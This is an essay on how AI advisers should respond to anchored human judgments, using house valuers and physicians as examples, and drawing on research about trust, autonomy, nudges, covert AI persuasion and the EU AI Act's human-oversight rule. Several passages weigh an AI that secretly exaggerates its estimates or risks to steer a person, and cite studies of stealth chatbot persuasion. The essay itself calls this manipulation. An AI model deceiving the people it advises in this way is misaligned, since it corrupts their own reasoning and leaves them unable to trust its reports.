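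Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how false alarms affect people monitoring a system with an automated warning. Frequent false alarms harmed performance more than frequent missed problems did. They made people less inclined to respond to an alarm and less reliant on the system when it was silent. In valuation software, frequent false flags could likewise lead valuers to ignore the correct ones and to stop finding the absence of a flag reassuring. This alert fatigue can affect even valuers who have nothing against the AI.

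A wrong correction damages trust differently, because it gives the valuer a specific error to remember. The first few disagreements probably matter most, because the AI has no record of success yet to offset a mistake. A firm could start by having the AI correct the valuer only when the gap is large and several closely comparable sales support the correction. In doubtful cases, the AI could ask open questions, which don't give a figure that could prove wrong.

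The firm should also tell valuers how past disagreements turned out. For example, the software could show that in the last 40 cases where the AI and a valuer differed by more than 10%, the sale price was closer to the AI's figure in 26. That would help valuers judge the AI by its record instead of by the one mistake they remember, and show them the 14 cases when they were right to disagree. If the record were broken down by type of house, a valuer could learn to follow the AI on modern flats and doubt it on old cottages, which would improve calibrated reliance even if average trust stayed the same.

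### What happens over months

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. The longest comparison of agreeing and disagreeing AI advisers described here is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. They assigned 1,364 people either to no AI or to 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI. People consistently found the agreeable AI more helpful and understanding, and were more inclined to act on its advice. Their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory of earlier chats.

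However, the challenging AI did not drive people away. About 84% of participants with an AI completed all 12 conversations, and dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants were paid to take part, with a bonus for finishing, so this shows only that people will put up with a challenging AI when they have a reason to. Employees whose firm requires them to use one also have a reason, but a member of the public can switch to another chatbot.

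Ibrahim and colleagues say that the effects could grow or level off over months or years. Their trial also couldn't measure calibrated reliance, because most of the personal dilemmas had no verifiable answer. Nobody seems to have followed professionals for a year while varying only whether their AI corrects, mirrors or flags their anchoring. House valuation would suit such a trial, because valuations can eventually be compared with sale prices. Researchers would need to record every valuation, including those made without the AI. If they used data only from the remaining users, an AI whose critics had stopped using it would look better than it was.

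## Does correcting a decision-maker respect their autonomy?

A valuer can fairly object to how an AI changed their mind even if they trust it, use it every day and make better estimates with it. The objection is usually about autonomy, which means governing one's own decisions.

Autonomy includes at least having the final say and deciding for one's own reasons, meaning reasons one understands and accepts. The valuer has the final say as long as they can submit £390,000 whatever the AI writes. But if they would justify that figure by the kitchen and the recent sales when they wrote it mostly because of the asking price, they aren't deciding for their own reasons.

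Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, draws a similar distinction using the example of a dieter. If the dieter gives in to a dessert, nobody has forced him, but he has acted against a commitment that matters to him. If his son takes the dessert away, he keeps the commitment but loses the final say. Enoch thinks full autonomy requires both, and also that the choice fits the person's commitments *because* the person made it. A valuer who means to go by the evidence but drifts towards the asking price is much like the dieter who gives in.

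The AI's possible replies rank differently on these two parts of autonomy. If only the final say matters, mirroring looks best, since it puts no pressure on the valuer. If deciding for one's own reasons matters, mirroring an anchored valuer is the worst reply, because the AI supplies a justification for a number that the seller chose. A correction puts more pressure on the valuer, but if it comes with reasons, the valuer can accept or reject them. A correction that gives only "£350,000" is hardly better than the asking price, because a valuer who adopts it has swapped one unexplained number for another. A flag respects both parts of autonomy if it leads the valuer to evidence.

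Some anchors may not reduce autonomy, though. All decisions have causes that people don't notice, and Enoch thinks it matters whether somebody intended the influence. He imagines a cafeteria owner who puts the bacon below eye level to help a customer keep kosher, and another who puts it there for no particular reason. The effect on the customer's choice is the same, but Enoch thinks the deliberate placement reduces autonomy more. On that view, a seller who sets a high price to pull estimates up interferes with the valuer's autonomy, while a number left over from another client's file mostly makes the valuer less accurate.

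### Controlling evidence for someone's own good

Courts often keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors, who might give them too much weight. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended rules like this as epistemic paternalism, which means controlling the evidence people see so that they are more likely to believe the truth.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that it is sometimes right to interfere with people's reasoning without waiting for them to agree, because they overestimate their own reasoning and so see why others need reasoning aids but not why they do. For example, the students whom Wilson and colleagues warned about anchoring thought the anchor affected other people more than themselves. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of a health department that makes clinicians use prediction models because the clinicians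 might overrate their own skill. A firm that hides the asking price until the valuer has written down a figure would be doing something similar.

The usual objection to correcting a decision-maker is that it disrespects their autonomy. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that such practices don't violate personal autonomy. That is plausible if a valuer still chooses the figure, but less so if the valuer never learns that the firm has hidden something from them.

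Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that an interference that improves one belief can distort others, because each piece of evidence affects how people interpret the rest. Anyone who interferes therefore needs to know a great deal about what the other person knows, and Joshi thinks they rarely do. For example, a valuer who sees a price of £400,000 on a street of £350,000 houses might look for a loft conversion, but might not look if the price were hidden.

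The firm can answer much of Joshi's objection by revealing the price after the valuer has recorded a figure. The objection is also weak when the number being removed plainly has nothing to do with the house.

### Nudges and boosts

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein proposed "nudges", which steer people without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A standard example is enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Valuation software that opens on recent sales, with the asking price one click away, would also be a nudge.

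Enoch objects that even a harmless and fully disclosed nudge reduces autonomy somewhat. If the customer avoids the bacon because of where the owner put it, he has kept his commitment, but the owner deserves part of the credit. Thaler and Sunstein answer that nobody can avoid influencing choices, because the cafeteria has to put the bacon somewhere and the software has to show something first. Enoch accepts this but thinks the intention to steer still matters. He also says that autonomy comes in degrees and that a nudge can be justified overall, so the disagreement may matter little for something as mild as the order of two screens.

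Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, adds that people can give others permission to nudge them. Someone who asks their spouse to plan healthy meals is still making their own decision. Likewise, a valuer could tick a box labelled "always show me the sales first".

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges, which steer a decision, from boosts, which improve people's ability to decide. They think the better choice depends on the circumstances and goals, but that boosts respect autonomy more. A boost needs people's cooperation, so what it does has to be clear to them, and they can decline it. Teaching valuers to write down a figure from the sales before they open the listing would be a boost. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest a test, which is to remove the help and see whether the behaviour lasts. BIT's reflective questions failed this test, because people who had answered them were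 no better at resisting biases afterwards than people who had received direct advice.

Bovens doubts that boosts are always morally better. His example is a chart about breast cancer screening, designed to be as easy to understand as possible. It shows that of 200 women, four die of breast cancer without screening and three die with it, but screening also leads three to go through treatment they never needed. Britain's health service declined to publish the chart, and Bovens wonders whether it feared that women would refuse screening. He suggests that if better understanding leads to more deaths, a health service might reasonably explain the risks a little less fully.

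One reply is that the woman is weighing risks to her own body, so the choice is hers even if it shortens some lives. Bovens grants that she has the right to decline. But this reply doesn't apply to a physician who misreads a patient's risk, because the life at stake is the patient's.

Warnings have worked poorly against anchoring, so it is unclear whether people can be taught to resist it. They may learn caution about AI more easily. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies in which a total of 3,208 people talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A short, general warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade gave some protection.

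### Is "you are anchored" more respectful than a rival estimate?

An AI that writes "You are anchored" is making a claim about the valuer's mind. It seems more respectful to write "Six sales point to £350,000", because the valuer can check that claim about the house and answer it.

But Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving reasons can also be disrespectful. Someone may explain the obvious to a competent adult because they don't trust that person to weigh the evidence, and the explanation can then be insulting or intrusive. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that persuading someone with reasons can be wrong, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will.

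If that is right, a valuer who asked the AI to check a figure has little reason to complain when it offers another one, but they did not ask it to diagnose their thinking. On Tsai's view, what matters is why the firm set the AI up to comment. If the firm checks only the valuers it considers weak, it shows distrust in them and probably picks the wrong people, since nobody can reliably measure who is prone to anchoring. If it checks every valuation in the same way, nobody has much reason to feel singled out.

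There is also a case for mentioning the anchor, however. A rival estimate may correct today's figure but leave the valuer unaware of how the asking price affected it, so the same thing happens on the next house. If the software has recorded that the valuer opened the listing before the sales, that is useful for the valuer to know. The most respectful reply is probably to give the rival estimate with its reasons and mention that the valuer opened the listing first. Saying "You are anchored" is worse mainly because the AI can't know that this is true of a single judgment.

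### Would the valuer accept the method if told?

Suppose a firm secretly adjusts what its AI shows valuers to offset the influence of the asking price. It could have the AI show £310,000 when its real estimate is £350,000, hoping that a valuer at £390,000 will move halfway. It could also hide the asking price or change the order of the sales. One way to judge these methods is to ask whether valuers would accept them if they knew about them.

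Exaggeration fails this test, because a valuer who learned that the AI understates its figures would add the difference back and have good reason to doubt everything else it wrote. Exaggeration is unreliable even when the valuer doesn't know about it, because people give less weight to advice that is far from their own view. It also prevents the valuer from deciding for their own reasons, since there are no honest reasons for a figure of £310,000. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An exaggerated estimate is manipulation by that definition, even if it makes the valuation more accurate.

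Hiding the asking price from valuers can pass the test. Researchers in drug trials agree not to know which patients received the drug, and this method works just as well when everyone knows it is being used. Valuers could agree to a similar rule, as long as the software tells them it is withholding the price and shows it to them later.

Whether reordering sales respects a valuer's autonomy depends on the rule used to order them. Most valuers would probably accept seeing the nearest and most recent sales first. They would be less happy to learn that the software put the cheapest sales at the top because the firm thought their estimates were too high. In a similar case of Enoch's, an employer gives staff good reasons to save for retirement but speaks in a deep voice because the employer assumes people trust deep voices. The staff are partly persuaded and partly nudged, and their choice is somewhat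 less their own.

If valuers would accept a method, the firm loses little by telling them about it. Enoch similarly argues that governments would respect people more by exposing how manipulative advertising works and explaining how to avoid its effect than by countering it with hidden influences.

### What an eight-week experiment found about hidden persuasion

Hidden persuasion may also be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

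| Type of persuasion | Shift in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, hidden | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One conversation, open | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The experiment doesn't show that honesty works better than stealth. The hidden chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to it, so people in the two groups probably encountered very different amounts of argument. The experiment also didn't involve anchoring. It measured opinions on a policy, which have no correct value to compare them with, and nobody started from a misleading number. An AI that secretly exaggerates a house price gives its figure when the valuer is already thinking about the price, and a single number can have a large effect. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that covertly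 correcting an anchor would fail.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do can reduce its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed one of 60 British policy issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Showing them its aim and exact instructions beforehand reduced its estimated effect on all 60 issues, whereas a label did little. To satisfy the test, a firm that steers its valuers would therefore have to tell them what it instructed the AI to do, not just add "AI-assisted" to the screen.

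An argument made openly can still be false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Belief in the theory rose substantially when the researchers had told the chatbot to argue for it, and fell substantially when the instruction was to argue against it. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative. Telling the chatbot to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. A person who accepts false reasons from an AI may still feel fully in charge of the decision, so an AI that corrects people should be accurate as well as explain its corrections.

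### Dependence and loss of skill

Having the final say does little for a decision-maker who can no longer tell when the AI is wrong. The European Parliament warned while the EU's AI Act was being drafted that people who rely on AI "miss opportunities to gain experience", as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) recount in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

Some evidence from medicine supports the warning. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI to help spot growths, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, so the drop is worrying. But the two periods involved different patients, and something else, such as workload, may also have changed.

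One experiment suggests that the kind of help matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave almost a thousand high-school students in Turkey different ways to practise mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers, designed with teachers' help, improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

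This is an argument for flags, which leave the work to the valuer. But the students were learning something new, while an experienced valuer already knows how to compare sales and mainly needs to keep in practice. Neither study measured anchoring. Mirroring may be the worst option for skill, because the valuer learns nothing from the AI, including what they got wrong, and people are more eager to return to an agreeable AI.

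Some dependence does no harm. Hardly anyone minds if valuers forget how to do long division. But a firm needs valuers who can still produce an independent estimate, because otherwise the AI's mistakes would go unnoticed. The firm could have them value one house in ten, chosen at random, without AI and compare those valuations with the eventual sale prices. That would keep valuers in practice and show whether they were getting worse.

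### How the law assigns the final say

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The rule's stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the power to override is largely there to protect the people affected by the system.

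These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. For systems used for purposes such as credit assessment and law enforcement, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

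Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The law therefore addresses the influence of the AI's number on a credit officer, but not that of last year's rating. An AI that mirrors its user could even make oversight appear to work, because a person who approves their own opinion isn't obviously deferring to the machine.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that suppliers will try to meet the duty by just printing a notice, and that warnings could make people reject good advice. They suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to preserve human autonomy. But they note that when someone wrongly overrides the AI, the consequences often fall on the organisation and the people whose cases it decides, rather than on the person who made the error.

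Under a US law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device and so avoids the regulation that devices face. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on the software. If software fails this condition, its maker may have to meet the rules for devices.

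This condition favours corrections with reasons over bare answers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new guidance on it in January 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the FDA will not enforce its device requirements on software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, so a direct correction needn't come with a list of alternatives. But the National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can really review the advice. For example, an emergency doctor with two minutes to rule out a lung clot may have no time to read the evidence.

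Being able to review the evidence also doesn't ensure that a clinician will review it well. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians accepted wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones when a citation seemed to support them.

### When somebody else bears the error

Most arguments about autonomy concern decisions people make about their own lives. An investor who ignores an AI's advice and holds on to falling shares loses their own money, and has a strong claim to make that choice. But when a physician ignores an AI's suggestion to test for a clot, the patient bears the risk. The physician's freedom to decide matters mainly because it tends to serve patients, so it carries less weight when it doesn't serve them.

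Interfering with someone is paternalistic only if it is for that person's own good. A hospital that makes a doctor reconsider a diagnosis is protecting the patient, so the doctor can't object to it as paternalism, but can still object to deception or pointless interruptions. The same goes for a mortgage lender that questions a valuation, since the buyer may be the one who overpays. Defendants' interests count both for and against correcting judges, because judicial independence also protects defendants.

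Giving doctors the final say helps patients only if doctors choose well when they disagree with the AI. In Chanda and colleagues' study, always following the AI would have produced more correct answers than the doctors' final choices did. This suggests that patients might do better on average if doctors gave up the final say.

That isn't enough to justify taking away a doctor's power to override the AI. The AI might be less accurate at another hospital or on unusual patients, and a doctor who must obey it couldn't act on what they see in the room. Patients also need someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. But a hospital should have to show that its doctors' overrides help patients. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, experts seldom thought the clinician's response to a red alert was justified.

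The test of whether people would accept a method if they knew about it should therefore include the patient. Few patients would accept an AI that noticed a missing diagnostic test and kept quiet to avoid offending the doctor. Some might accept an AI that secretly exaggerated the risk of a clot to get a stubborn doctor's attention, if it worked. But the doctor might then repeat the false risk to the patient, who has to decide whether to have the test or the treatment. This would undermine the patient's autonomy in a decision about their own life.

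A hospital has options between saying nothing and forcing doctors to follow its alerts. It could let doctors dismiss minor alerts freely, ask for a one-line reason when they reject a warning about something dangerous, and have a colleague look at the case when a mistake could be fatal. The colleague should read the symptoms before seeing the first doctor's diagnosis. A doctor would still make the decision, but the patient would no longer depend entirely on one doctor who might be anchored.
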